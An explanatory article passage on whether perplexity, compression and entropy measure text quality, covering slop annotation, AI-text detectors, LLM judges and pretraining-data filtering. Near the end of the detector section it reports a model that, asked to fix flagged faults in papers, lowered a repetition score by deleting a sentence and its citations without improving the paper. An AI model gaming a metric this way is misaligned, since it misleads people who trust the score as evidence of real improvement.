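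The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, worked better, with a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. For example, "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", written twice, has six different words among 20, for a ratio of 0.3. The measure works here because repetition was the main fault. A list of 20 different, unrelated words would have the maximum ratio of 1, though it wouldn't be fluent, and Macocco and colleagues caution that the measure may miss subtler damage from better steering methods.

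### Short answers with higher perplexity

Less helpful text isn't always more predictable. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to answer questions without using commas, the word "the" or other common elements. The answers became shorter and left out much of the content. Ten people compared them with ordinary answers, without knowing which were which, and rated them 17% to 47% less comprehensive, depending on the model.

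The chatbots could do better by first answering freely and then rewriting the answer to obey the rule. For 20 pairs of question and rule, the researchers used each chatbot's base model to compute the perplexity of all three versions.

| Model | Free answer | Shortened answer | Rewritten answer | Length kept, shortened | Length kept, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 49% | 96% |
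| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 13% | 59% |

The shortened answers had higher perplexity than the free ones for all three models. They also had higher perplexity than the rewritten answers for Llama and Qwen, but lower for Mistral. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that a preference for more probable text doesn't explain why the chatbots shortened their answers. They attribute the problem to planning, since the chatbots could write longer answers that obeyed the rule but didn't when given the rule and the question together.

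However, a short answer can have a higher perplexity than a long one and still be more probable as a whole. Llama's answers averaged 685 tokens without a rule and 297 when it had to avoid commas. The total surprisal would be about 403 nats for the long answer at a perplexity of 1.8, and about 272 for the short one at 2.5. The perplexities therefore don't rule out a preference for probable answers. Length has an even stronger effect in translation, where the most probable output is often an empty string, as Meister and colleagues note. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by making every continuation 30 tokens long.

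### Perplexity as a measure of creativity

Some researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of creativity because creative writing is supposed to surprise the reader. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, using 100 stories by people from an online writing forum and 100 by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed each story's perplexity with the base version of Llama 3 8B. Volunteers rated each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it.

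All the correlations with perplexity were weak, and almost all were negative, so if anything, readers preferred the more predictable stories. The strongest correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness (how well the story achieves its aim) and −0.21 for elaboration (richness of detail). A rank correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, far too little to judge a single story by its perplexity. The relation appeared mainly among the human-written stories and was negligible among the others.

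Tutone and colleagues also measured the compressibility of each story's grammar by replacing every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compressing the result. The compression ratio, which is higher when sentence structure is more repetitive, correlated at +0.29 with readers' ratings of elaboration. This was the strongest positive correlation between any automatic measure and the readers' ratings. Readers may see parallel sentences as a sign of detailed description. Length could also explain the result, because longer texts usually compress better and have more room for detail.

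The ratings were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The 115 volunteers gave 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story. They could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. If the researchers computed perplexity only for the English versions, many volunteers rated different wording from what the model scored. Ratings of creativity are also a different test from expert labels of "slop", or low-quality AI writing.

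### Whether machine judges favour predictable text

Developers often use language models instead of people to judge writing. Because these models are trained to predict text, they might give higher scores to text that is easier for them to predict. If so, their scores would partly measure perplexity, even when developers ask them to rate something else.

Tutone and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate the same 200 stories and used the same model to compute their perplexity. Stories with lower perplexity, which the model could predict more easily, tended to receive higher ratings on all 11 qualities. The correlations were weak for creativity and surprise but moderate for originality and novelty.

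The judge also preferred stories by language models much more consistently than the human readers did. These are some of the average ratings.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

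The readers' preferences were statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration, while Llama's were significant for all 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama had not written any of the stories, so the bias may be toward a style that language models share.

Low perplexity may not be the reason for the preference. If the AI stories were easier to predict but Llama rated them highly for another reason, such as their polish, perplexity and ratings would still be correlated. Tutone and colleagues therefore also looked at each group separately. Among the human-written stories, lower perplexity still went with higher ratings from Llama. Among the AI stories, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction, but Llama gave most of them the top score, so there was little variation for perplexity to explain.

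Even for the human-written stories, the judge's higher scores for predictable text may reflect quality rather than bias, because human readers also rated the more predictable stories higher, especially for fluency and effectiveness. A better test of bias would take stories that people rated equally and check whether the judge scored the more predictable ones higher.

A judge's instructions may matter too. Macocco and colleagues told their judge to look for repetitive and unnatural wording, and its fluency scores had no overall correlation with perplexity, even though the perplexity came from a smaller model in the same family. The test format also matters. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score Llama's answers one at a time, the rules appeared to reduce quality by only 3.5%. When the same judge saw the ordinary and restricted answers side by side, it rated the restricted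 ones 23.4% less comprehensive. Llama 3.3 70B rated the stories one at a time, so its near-perfect scores may hide differences that a direct comparison would have revealed.

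## Measuring low-quality AI writing with compression and entropy

"Slop" is a popular word for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, define it as AI-generated text that can look correct but is some combination of generic, wordy, inaccurate and irrelevant, and offers the reader little of value. They add that not all AI-generated text is slop and that people can write sloppily too. Compression and entropy seem like natural ways to measure slop, because repetitive text compresses well and text with little content should carry little information per word.

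*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) proposes a different definition of slop, based on three typical features: superficial competence, little effort by the person who requested the text, and suitability for mass production. Effort is part of how a text was produced, so measuring the text alone cannot establish it.

### What professional editors marked

Shaib and colleagues first asked 19 people working in fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition. The researchers sorted the answers into seven faults: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias (including the lack of any point of view), poor structure (including repetition and formulaic writing), incoherence and unsuitable tone.

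Three copy editors, each with at least 15 years of experience, then read news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search queries averaging 55 words. The news articles included human-written originals, versions by models such as GPT-4o, and model versions written to avoid typical AI wording. The editors decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages.

| Pair of editors | Kappa for the overall label, all texts | Kappa for the overall label, news only | Overlap of highlighted passages, news |
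|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Editors 1 and 2 agreed most about where the faults were and least about whether the text was slop. The overlap figures somewhat overstate agreement because they count it as perfect when neither editor highlights anything. Kappa can understate agreement when a label is uncommon, and the editors called only about 36% of texts slop. But Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

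Irrelevance, low density and unsuitable tone best predicted the overall slop label. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. Low density significantly predicted the labels of two editors, but no single fault significantly predicted the third's. An automatic measure could therefore agree with one editor about what counts as slop but not with another.

### How automatic measures did

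Shaib and colleagues used existing measures for the faults where they could, with GPT-2's probabilities for information density, compression ratio for repetition and a readability formula for complicated vocabulary. They had no reliable measure for relevance, coherence or tone, which include two of the three best predictors of the overall label. Repetition, which compression ratio measures, didn't significantly predict that label.

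They then trained simple classifiers to predict the editors' labels from several sets of features. Syntactic features, such as part-of-speech proportions and the depth of sentence structure, reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, and the other sets did worse. But on news alone, the set that included compression ratio and GPT-2's probabilities did best. In an earlier version of the paper, a classifier using this set had an average precision of 0.52 on news, where 25% of the texts were slop, and 0.55 on search answers, where 27% were. A random ranking would score about 0.25 and 0.27, so these measures helped identify slop, but the classifier still made many errors.

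When Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the editors' guide and asked whether each text was slop, its agreement with the human labels was no better than chance (kappa = 0.01). It labelled 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about 34% for the editors, and found only 12% of the texts they had labelled as slop. When the researchers asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5 flagged far more texts than the editors did. It found passages with low information density in every text and irrelevant passages in 91%, while the editors found them in 32% and 27%.

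### Does high entropy mean empty text?

Shaib and colleagues measured information density by averaging the entropy of GPT-2's predictions for each token over the text. They interpret a higher average as *lower* density, and therefore a possible sign of slop. This reverses the usual interpretation, in which less predictable text carries more information.

Their example of low-density writing begins "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology", a string of stock phrases that GPT-2 should predict easily. If it does, the passage's low entropy would count as a sign of dense writing. A text that repeated one sentence many times would score as even denser, because the model would come to assign each next word a probability near 1.

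The reversed reading has some merit, though. Entropy counts every choice between words, including choices that make no difference to the reader. If five near-synonyms are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2.3 bits, but the reader learns almost nothing from which one the writer picked. Vague prose may leave many such choices open, so it can have higher entropy than a precise technical sentence, which may allow only one word. Semantic entropy corrects for this variation in wording in short answers, but an ordinary average over tokens doesn't.

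The study doesn't settle which reading is right. Its classifiers learned from the editors' labels whether a high value of each measure indicated slop or its absence, so they would have done equally well if the paper's interpretation were backwards. Shaib and colleagues relied on earlier work to justify the individual measures, and the classifiers' combined scores don't show how well entropy or compression ratio would do alone. A linear relation may also be too simple, since people rated GPT-2's text poorly both when it was very improbable and when it was very probable.

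### Repetition within a text and across a collection

Compression ratio can measure repetition within a single text or across many. Compressing one text shows how much it reuses its own words and phrases. Compressing many texts joined into one file also captures the phrases they share. Suppose a chatbot begins each of ten answers with the same sentence, but no answer repeats itself. The ten separate ratios don't reflect the shared opening, but in the joined file gzip can replace nine of the ten openings with short references to an earlier copy.

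gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English. In a file of 450-word articles, it can compare each article with about the previous 12, and in a file of 50-word summaries, with about the previous 100. It therefore misses a phrase that recurs only at greater distances, and changing the order of the texts can change the result.

Text length affects compression ratios even more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared 500 news articles with summaries written by journalists and by six models. The researchers compressed each collection twice, once in full and once with every text cut to the length of the shortest summary of the same article. A higher compression ratio means more repetition.

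| Collection | Average length in words | Ratio, full texts | Ratio, shortened texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of the articles | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4's summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| StableLM's summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2's summaries | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Judged by the full texts, professional journalists' articles are more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries, because a long article keeps returning to the same names and subjects. Shortening the texts removes the difference. The articles and their first three sentences then also get almost the same compression ratio, as expected, because the shortened versions consist largely of the same opening words.

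Llama 2's ratio rises instead of falling, possibly because its summaries share a stock opening, which takes up more of a shortened text. Shortening the texts removes the effect of length, but it can change what the ratio measures. It also discards any repetition near the end of long texts, and adding a source with shorter texts means recalculating all the other ratios.

It is better to compare texts that already have similar lengths. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares three sets of human writing whose texts average 370 to 375 words. The compression ratio was 2.90 when people wrote alone, 2.94 when they had help from GPT-3, and 3.06 when they had help from a version trained to follow instructions. The sets written with a model's help were more repetitive overall, but the differences are small and don't show whether readers liked the individual texts less.

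Compression ratio was less useful for telling current models apart. For *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) had 18 models write emails, essays, social media posts and workplace messages, with up to ten attempts at each of 112 tasks. The researchers dropped compression ratio as a measure after a pilot because the models' confidence intervals overlapped.

They also rejected a measure of vocabulary that rises when a text goes longer without repeating words. All 18 models scored higher on it than human writing in all four categories. For emails, where lengths were most similar, the models scored between 107 and 150, compared with 101.5 for messages by employees of the energy company Enron. The human texts were old and answered different requests, so the comparison isn't fair, but it is evidence against treating a narrow vocabulary as a general mark of AI writing.

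Roongta and colleagues found much larger differences with a simpler test, which measured how often a model began its attempts at the same task with the same five words. Their results imply that, on average, the most common opening appeared in about nine of ten attempts by Mistral Large and about three of ten by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral Large's vocabulary was about as varied as the other models'. A reader who saw only one of its emails could not notice the repetition.

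### Why gzip and perplexity can disagree

Studies of human and machine text disagree about which compresses better. Hadad and colleagues compared human-written passages with continuations of the same texts by six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. At matched lengths of about 480 words, the machine text was more compressible. The gap widened after about 20 sentences, because the machine text became steadily more repetitive while the human text didn't. But GPT's vocabulary was comparatively varied, so its repetition came more from recurring patterns than from a small vocabulary.

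Hadad and colleagues found a similar gap between Wikipedia and the more compressible Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which an AI system rewrites and expands Wikipedia's articles. But short posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were slightly less compressible than posts by people on Reddit. They suggest that short posts leave little room for long-range repetition, and that instructions to write conversationally may also have made the agents' language less regular.

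In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) also found that machine text was harder to compress, although GPT-2 could predict it more easily. They used 200 samples from a dataset in which most of the machine text comes from BLOOMZ, an older open model.

| Text | Compression ratio with gzip | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.85 | 40.0 |
| Machine | 1.70 | 30.2 |

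The two columns are compatible because gzip exploits only repetition within the text, while GPT-2 also uses learned patterns of which words usually go together. The sentence "Spending time outdoors can improve your mood, reduce stress and support better sleep" contains hardly any repeated strings, but each phrase is easy to predict for a model trained on many health articles. In "The river was cold. The river was deep. The river took my uncle's piano," gzip can shorten the repeated opening, but a language model will give "piano" a low probability.

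Creanga and Dinu offer much the same explanation, that models choose safe, probable continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than human writers. Perplexity and compression ratio can rank two texts differently because GPT-2 finds a great deal of regularity that gzip misses, and one text can have more of this regularity while the other has more plain repetition. A compression ratio of 1.85 means that gzip needs about 4.3 bits per character, whereas a GPT-2 perplexity of 40 is about 5.3 bits per token, or 1.2 bits per character if a token averages 4.5 characters.

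Length may partly explain the conflict with Hadad and colleagues' results. Creanga and Dinu don't report matching the lengths of their 200 samples, and in the same dataset the human texts averaged 62 verbs and the machine texts 50. If the machine texts were shorter, gzip would have had less repeated text to compress. The choice of models and subjects could matter too. A low compression ratio therefore isn't a general sign of human authorship, let alone of good writing.

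### Why authorship isn't quality

Many programs for detecting machine-written text start by measuring perplexity, because language models tend to produce words to which other models also assign high probability. But the subject of a text also affects its perplexity. A chatbot's story about a beekeeping astronaut may have high perplexity because the user asked for something odd.

Binoculars, a detector from 2024, tries to correct for this by using two closely related models. It divides the text's average surprisal under one model by the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, a measure of how surprising one model's expectations are to the other:

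$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average surprisal of the text}}{\text{average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions}}$$

Binoculars divides a text's average surprisal by its cross-entropy and treats a low score as a sign of machine authorship. Suppose a chatbot's text on an ordinary subject has an average surprisal of 3 bits and a cross-entropy of 4 bits, while its text on an odd subject has 4.5 and 6. Their perplexities are 8 and about 23, but both have a score of 0.75. A human text with 6 bits on both measures has a score of 1.

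Early reports gave detectors of this kind AUROCs of around 0.95, but the detectors can mistake predictable human writing for machine text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors classified more than half of these essays as machine-written, but made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to use common words and constructions, which lowers perplexity. Binoculars, a later detector, handled essays by non-native writers about equally well with and without grammar corrections, according to its developers.

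Binoculars did much worse on scientific papers in more recent tests. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on similar problems. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.683. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the human papers, it flagged 24% of the AI papers, which would be about 20 human papers and 93 AI ones. The papers were too long for the scoring models to process at once, so the researchers averaged the scores of separate sections. The detector might do better on other kinds of text.

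Even a perfect detector of AI authorship wouldn't measure quality. Oh and colleagues tested whether machine-like prose is a sign of poor work, using papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In most comparisons, the detectors rated accepted papers as more machine-like than rejected ones. Roongta and colleagues gave Pangram, a commercial detector, 18 texts by six models. It correctly labelled every one as 100% AI-generated, so its scores couldn't distinguish the better texts from the worse ones.

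Oh and colleagues had more success with features of the whole paper. The share of sentences that copy at least half their wording from earlier sections separated AI papers from human ones with an AUROC of 0.727, slightly better than Binoculars. The share of sections, tables and figures that no other section mentions reached 0.895. These comparisons still mix authorship with quality, because every human paper in the pairs had been good enough for a leading conference or journal. But a score combining six such features was also associated with lower ratings from ICLR's reviewers, and it separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in all nine years.

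A model can also improve such a score without improving the paper. When Oh and colleagues gave a model the definitions and locations of the faults and asked it to revise the papers, it often lowered the scores in unhelpful ways. In one paper, it reduced the measure of repeated text to zero by deleting a repeated sentence and its four citations.

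## Filtering web pages for pretraining by perplexity

A score may still be useful for filtering web pages even if it doesn't separate good essays from bad ones, because many pages consist of menus, keyword lists, spam or broken text. Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, an archive that releases a new snapshot of the web every month. The February 2019 snapshot alone held about 3 billion pages, too many for people to read, so developers use automatic scores to decide which pages a model should learn from. Quality here means usefulness for training, which can differ from how much readers enjoy a page.

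### Scoring pages against Wikipedia

The best-known early procedure comes from Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*. It has four steps:

1. Remove paragraphs that also occur on other pages. Duplicates made up 70% of the text, including many menus and cookie warnings.
2. Identify the language of each page, and discard pages whose language is unclear.
3. Train a small language model on the Wikipedia of that language, and compute the page's perplexity under it.
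4. Split the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity: the "head" (lowest), the "middle" and the "tail" (highest).

The scoring model predicts each token from only the four tokens before it. It is much weaker than a modern language model but fast enough to score billions of pages. Low perplexity means a page's phrases resemble those of an encyclopedia.

To test the scores, Wenzek and colleagues used each part to train word embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as lists of numbers. They then measured how well the embeddings solved word analogies.

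| Part of the data | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Tail | 62.0% | 59.9% |

Lower perplexity went with better embeddings in both languages. In English, the gap in embedding quality between the middle and the tail was more than three times the gap between the head and the middle, so perplexity was better at identifying the worst third than at ranking the other two.

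The tail contained keyword lists, but also conversational blog comments and specialised forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues thought some of this text could be useful for particular purposes, so they deleted nothing on the basis of perplexity. They also set the boundaries separately for each language. The English scoring model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, so perplexities aren't comparable between the two languages.

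Others used the procedure as a filter. *CCMatrix* (2019), which collected sentences and their translations from the web, kept only pages with low perplexity.

### Filtered text that taught models less

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a paper from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, provided evidence against such filtering. It presented a training collection drawn from 22 sources, including research papers, books, computer code and court opinions. Models trained on this collection performed better than models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl or on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl.

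The comparison between the other two collections was more surprising. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that models trained on text filtered by perplexity did worse on certain tasks than models trained on unfiltered text. Two such collections can differ in other ways, such as how thoroughly their makers removed duplicates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity. But it casts doubt on the assumption that text closer to Wikipedia is always better for training.

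Gao then tested how strict a filter should be, using a classifier instead of perplexity. The classifier distinguished ordinary Common Crawl pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Gao made several 40-gigabyte training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the pages, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks first rose and then fell.

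Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. A strict filter selects pages that share the surface features of the reference text, whether or not the pages are good. In a second test, Gao measured how much of the filtered text resembled books by unpublished authors. This share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the pages, then fell sharply. The share that resembled medical abstracts fell earlier. If the classifier had recognised good writing in general, both shares should have risen.

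A perplexity score based on Wikipedia has the same weakness, because it also measures how closely a page resembles a reference text. It would favour an encyclopedic page over an equally good novel or repair manual.

### Keeping the middle

Later filters train the scoring model on a sample of the collection to be filtered instead of an outside reference, and they remove the pages with the highest and lowest perplexity. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, attribute the success of perplexity filtering to two earlier studies, by Marion and colleagues (2023) and Ankner and colleagues (2024). Ankner and colleagues tried keeping 25%, 50% and 75% of the text, and got the best results with 50%.

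This newer rule treats very low perplexity as a warning sign. It favors pages that are about as predictable as most others, whereas the Wikipedia rule ranks the most predictable page highest.

A filter that keeps pages in "the middle" can also work in two ways. It can remove the pages with the highest and lowest perplexities, or the pages furthest from the median. Seo and colleagues describe their perplexity filter in both ways. If five pages have perplexities of 2, 10, 20, 40 and 200 and the filter removes two, the first rule drops 2 and 200, while the second drops 40 and 200. Perplexity has no upper limit but can't fall below 1, so the second rule will remove mostly unpredictable pages and spare repetitive ones. Measuring distance on the logarithm of perplexity would correct for this, since 2 and 200 are both a factor of ten from 20.

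### What lies at the two ends

Text with very low perplexity is often repetitive, like the string of "Carrots are carrot" in tests by Macocco and colleagues. Seo and colleagues note that perplexity often fails to distinguish repetitive noise from valid text. Boilerplate such as a cookie notice can also have low perplexity because it appears on thousands of pages in the scoring model's training data.

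Both effects depend on the scoring model. The model in the CCNet procedure predicts each token from only the previous four, so it gives a repeated paragraph the same perplexity the tenth time as the first. It was also trained on Wikipedia, where cookie notices are rare, so it may assign them high perplexity. The same notice could therefore have low perplexity under one scoring model and high perplexity under another.

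Pages with high perplexity include both noise and useful text. Seo and colleagues looked at pages that perplexity singled out but simpler word statistics didn't. Many had a normal mix of words and looked like proper sentences but made no sense on closer reading. Perplexity is good for catching such pages, but it is also high for text in a rare language, computer code in a collection of prose, and technical papers with unusual terms.

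Rare facts have the same problem. Suppose that a general paragraph about the benefits of exercise has an average surprisal of 3 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 8. A 100-token paragraph about the history of a village is equally easy to predict, except for ten tokens in names, dates and numbers, which have 14 bits each. Its average is

$$\frac{90 \times 3 + 10 \times 14}{100} = 4.1 \text{ bits}$$

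This gives a perplexity of about 17, twice that of the paragraph on exercise, and all of the difference comes from the tokens that state facts. The facts are arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. A filter that removes unpredictable pages will tend to remove the pages with the most such facts, along with pages of random characters.

### A filter that only counts words

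Seo and colleagues wanted a filter that would take less compute than perplexity and be more reliable on text unlike the scoring model's training data. Their filter uses only how often each token occurs in the whole collection. Words such as "the" and "is" are very common, while words that carry the subject matter, such as "president", are rarer. Normal sentences mix the two in fairly stable proportions, so an unusual mix suggests that a page is low quality.

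If *p(x)* is a token's share of all tokens in the collection, each page *d* gets two numbers:

$$\mu_d = \text{mean of } \log p(x_i), \qquad \sigma_d = \text{standard deviation of } p(x_i)$$

The filter removes pages on which either number is far from its median. Suppose that half the words in a normal sentence each make up 1 in 50 words of the collection, and the other half each make up 1 in 10,000. The mean of the base-10 logarithms of these frequencies is about −2.85, and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves is about 0.01. For a list of nouns that each make up 1 in 10,000 words, the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is zero, so both numbers are far from those of the normal sentence.

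Pages with an extreme mean consisted mostly of line breaks and spaces, or of foreign text and special characters. Pages with an unusual standard deviation were often lists of words without sentences. When each method removed 10% of the pages, nearly half of the pages that perplexity filtering removed also had an extreme mean.

Seo and colleagues had each filter select about half of 6.3 billion tokens from Dolma, a public training collection made up mostly of web pages. They then trained models with 137 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each selection. The perplexity filter used a scoring model with 137 million parameters. The scores below are averages over 20 benchmarks, rescaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

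| Selection method | Model with 137 million parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Larger model, symbolic problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 4.96 | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| Classifier trained on reference text | 5.39 | 7.09 | 11.93 |
| Similarity to reference text in short word sequences | 5.60 | 7.56 | 12.67 |
| Perplexity | 5.26 | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Word frequency | 6.65 | 9.20 | 11.13 |

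All the scores are low because the models were small and had little training. The word-frequency filter had the best average at both sizes. It still scored higher than the perplexity filter when Seo and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters for longer.

Its lead over perplexity in the larger model came from two of the five kinds of task, language understanding and symbolic problems. Perplexity was slightly ahead on the other three, which were world knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. For the smaller model, perplexity was worse than both methods that use reference text.

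The methods differ more clearly in computing time. For this collection, perplexity filtering took 216 GPU-hours, 160 of them to train the scoring model, while word-frequency filtering took 15 minutes on ordinary processors. The paper describes this as a saving of more than a thousandfold, but 216 divided by 0.25 is 864, and that ratio compares GPU-hours with elapsed time. In elapsed time, perplexity filtering took 27 hours on eight GPUs, about 100 times as long as word-frequency filtering. Even this smaller ratio matters for a collection thousands of times larger.

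The word-frequency filter can't detect grammar, coherence or truth, because shuffling the words of a page doesn't change their frequencies. If this filter does as well as perplexity, much of the benefit of perplexity filtering may come from removing pages that aren't ordinary text.

### The best band depends on the rest of the collection

Removing unusual text hurt performance on symbolic problems, which include programming and mathematics, as the last column of the table shows. The random half gave the best results on these problems, and the half selected by perplexity gave by far the worst. About 13% of Dolma is computer code, and Seo and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed small but useful portions of code and mathematics.

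On a collection consisting mainly of code, perplexity filtering had the opposite effect in the larger model, raising its average on six symbolic benchmarks from 9.51 to 11.21. The smaller model's average fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82. Code is an outlier among web pages, so a filter could remove a program there but keep the same program in a code collection, where code is typical.

A language's share of the collection also affects how much of its text a filter removes. Seo and colleagues added Chinese text to an English collection and removed the 10% of pages with the most extreme average word frequency. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English text, the filter removed nearly all of it. At 20%, it removed only about a tenth, no more than a random filter would. For Turkish, the removal rate came close to that level only at a larger share. The filter removed 50% of the Turkish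 text when it was 1% of the size of the English text, 20% when it was a fifth of the size, and 13% when the two were equal.

The paper describes this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages. That may be right for a model meant for English speakers. But the Chinese pages were just as well written in each case, so the score doesn't measure a property of the page alone.

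A developer can change which pages count as typical by changing the text used to compute word frequencies. When Seo and colleagues added code to that text, but still selected training pages only from Dolma, the larger model's score on symbolic problems rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and its overall average from 9.20 to 9.48.

The amount of text to keep also depends on the task. These are results for the word-frequency filter and the larger model.

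| Share of text kept | Average | World knowledge | Common sense | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.21 | 7.03 | 7.06 | 7.36 |
| 50% | 9.20 | 9.53 | 11.27 | 11.13 |
| 81% | 8.79 | 10.04 | 7.67 | 13.04 |

Keeping half the data gave the best average score, but a looser filter was better for world knowledge and symbolic problems. This would make sense if rare facts and code are near the edges of the perplexity range, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

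A test of rare terms by Seo and colleagues is more reassuring. They inserted invented words, each made of two very rare tokens, into typical passages of 512 tokens. With seven such words, 98% of the passages stayed within the middle half of the collection, but with nine, only 67% did. They consider seven a generous limit because the title of a Wikipedia article appears only about once in a passage of this length. But a technical passage usually has more than one rare term, and one from a chemistry paper could easily have nine. The test also used word frequencies, so it doesn't show how many rare terms a perplexity filter would tolerate.

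### Sites where prediction goes with better scores

All these filters assume in advance which perplexities are good. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) instead looks for websites whose text is predicted better by models that do better on a benchmark. Training on those sites may help with the benchmark.

They measured how well 90 public models predicted pages from 9,841 websites, in bits per byte, and collected the models' benchmark scores. For each site *j*, they compared every pair of models:

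$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \mathrm{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\big(\mathrm{rank}_j(x_k) - \mathrm{rank}_j(x_l)\big)$$

Here *y* is a model's error on the benchmark, and *x* is its bits per byte on the site. A pair of models adds to the total if the one with the higher error also predicts the site less well. The next table shows the calculation for three models and three sites.

| Model | Benchmark error | Site A, bits per byte | Site B, bits per byte | Site C, bits per byte |
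|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Middling | 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Worst | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Score of the site, γ | | 8 | 4 | −8 |

The three sites are equally predictable on average, so a perplexity filter couldn't separate them. The method of Thrush and colleagues would take text from site A first, then from site B, until it had enough. In their main experiments, they then trained a simple classifier to recognise pages similar to the selected text, which let them select individual pages instead of whole sites.

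The researchers tested the method by training models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion selected tokens. Its average rank across eight benchmarks was 1.75 among seven methods, where 1 is best, compared with 3.75 for training without selection. The best method, at 1.375, was a hand-built classifier with a language filter that they chose to suit each benchmark.

The researchers then announced larger experiments before running them, which made it harder to report only favourable results. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and scores averaged over 22 benchmarks, the method beat the hand-built classifier on a lightly processed collection, and its advantage grew with model size. It brought no benefit on a collection that had already been heavily filtered, where nearly all the sites had correlations between 0.29 and 0.33, so the method had little basis for choosing among them.

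Larger models tend both to predict text better and to score better on benchmarks, so most sites will have a positive correlation whatever they contain. A model's average loss over all the sites predicted its benchmark rank almost as well as the weighted selection did. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, average loss accounted for 86% of the variation and the weighted selection for 89%. The method depends on the small differences between sites that remain after this shared effect. It also defines quality as whatever helps with the chosen benchmark, so changing the benchmark can change the selection.

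### Less compressible examples for fine-tuning

For instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning on example conversations, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Entropy Law* that the examples should be hard to compress together. Ten good answers to nearly the same question can all pass a filter that scores each answer separately, but they teach a model less than ten answers on different subjects.

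The "entropy law" relates a model's performance to its loss early in training and to the compression ratio and average quality of its training data. If quality and consistency stay the same, a higher compression ratio should mean worse performance. The selection program ZIP starts with examples that compress poorly on their own, then repeatedly adds examples that keep the compression ratio of the growing collection low.

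They selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and gave the other methods the same number of tokens. The scores come from MT-bench, in which a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale.

| Selection method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
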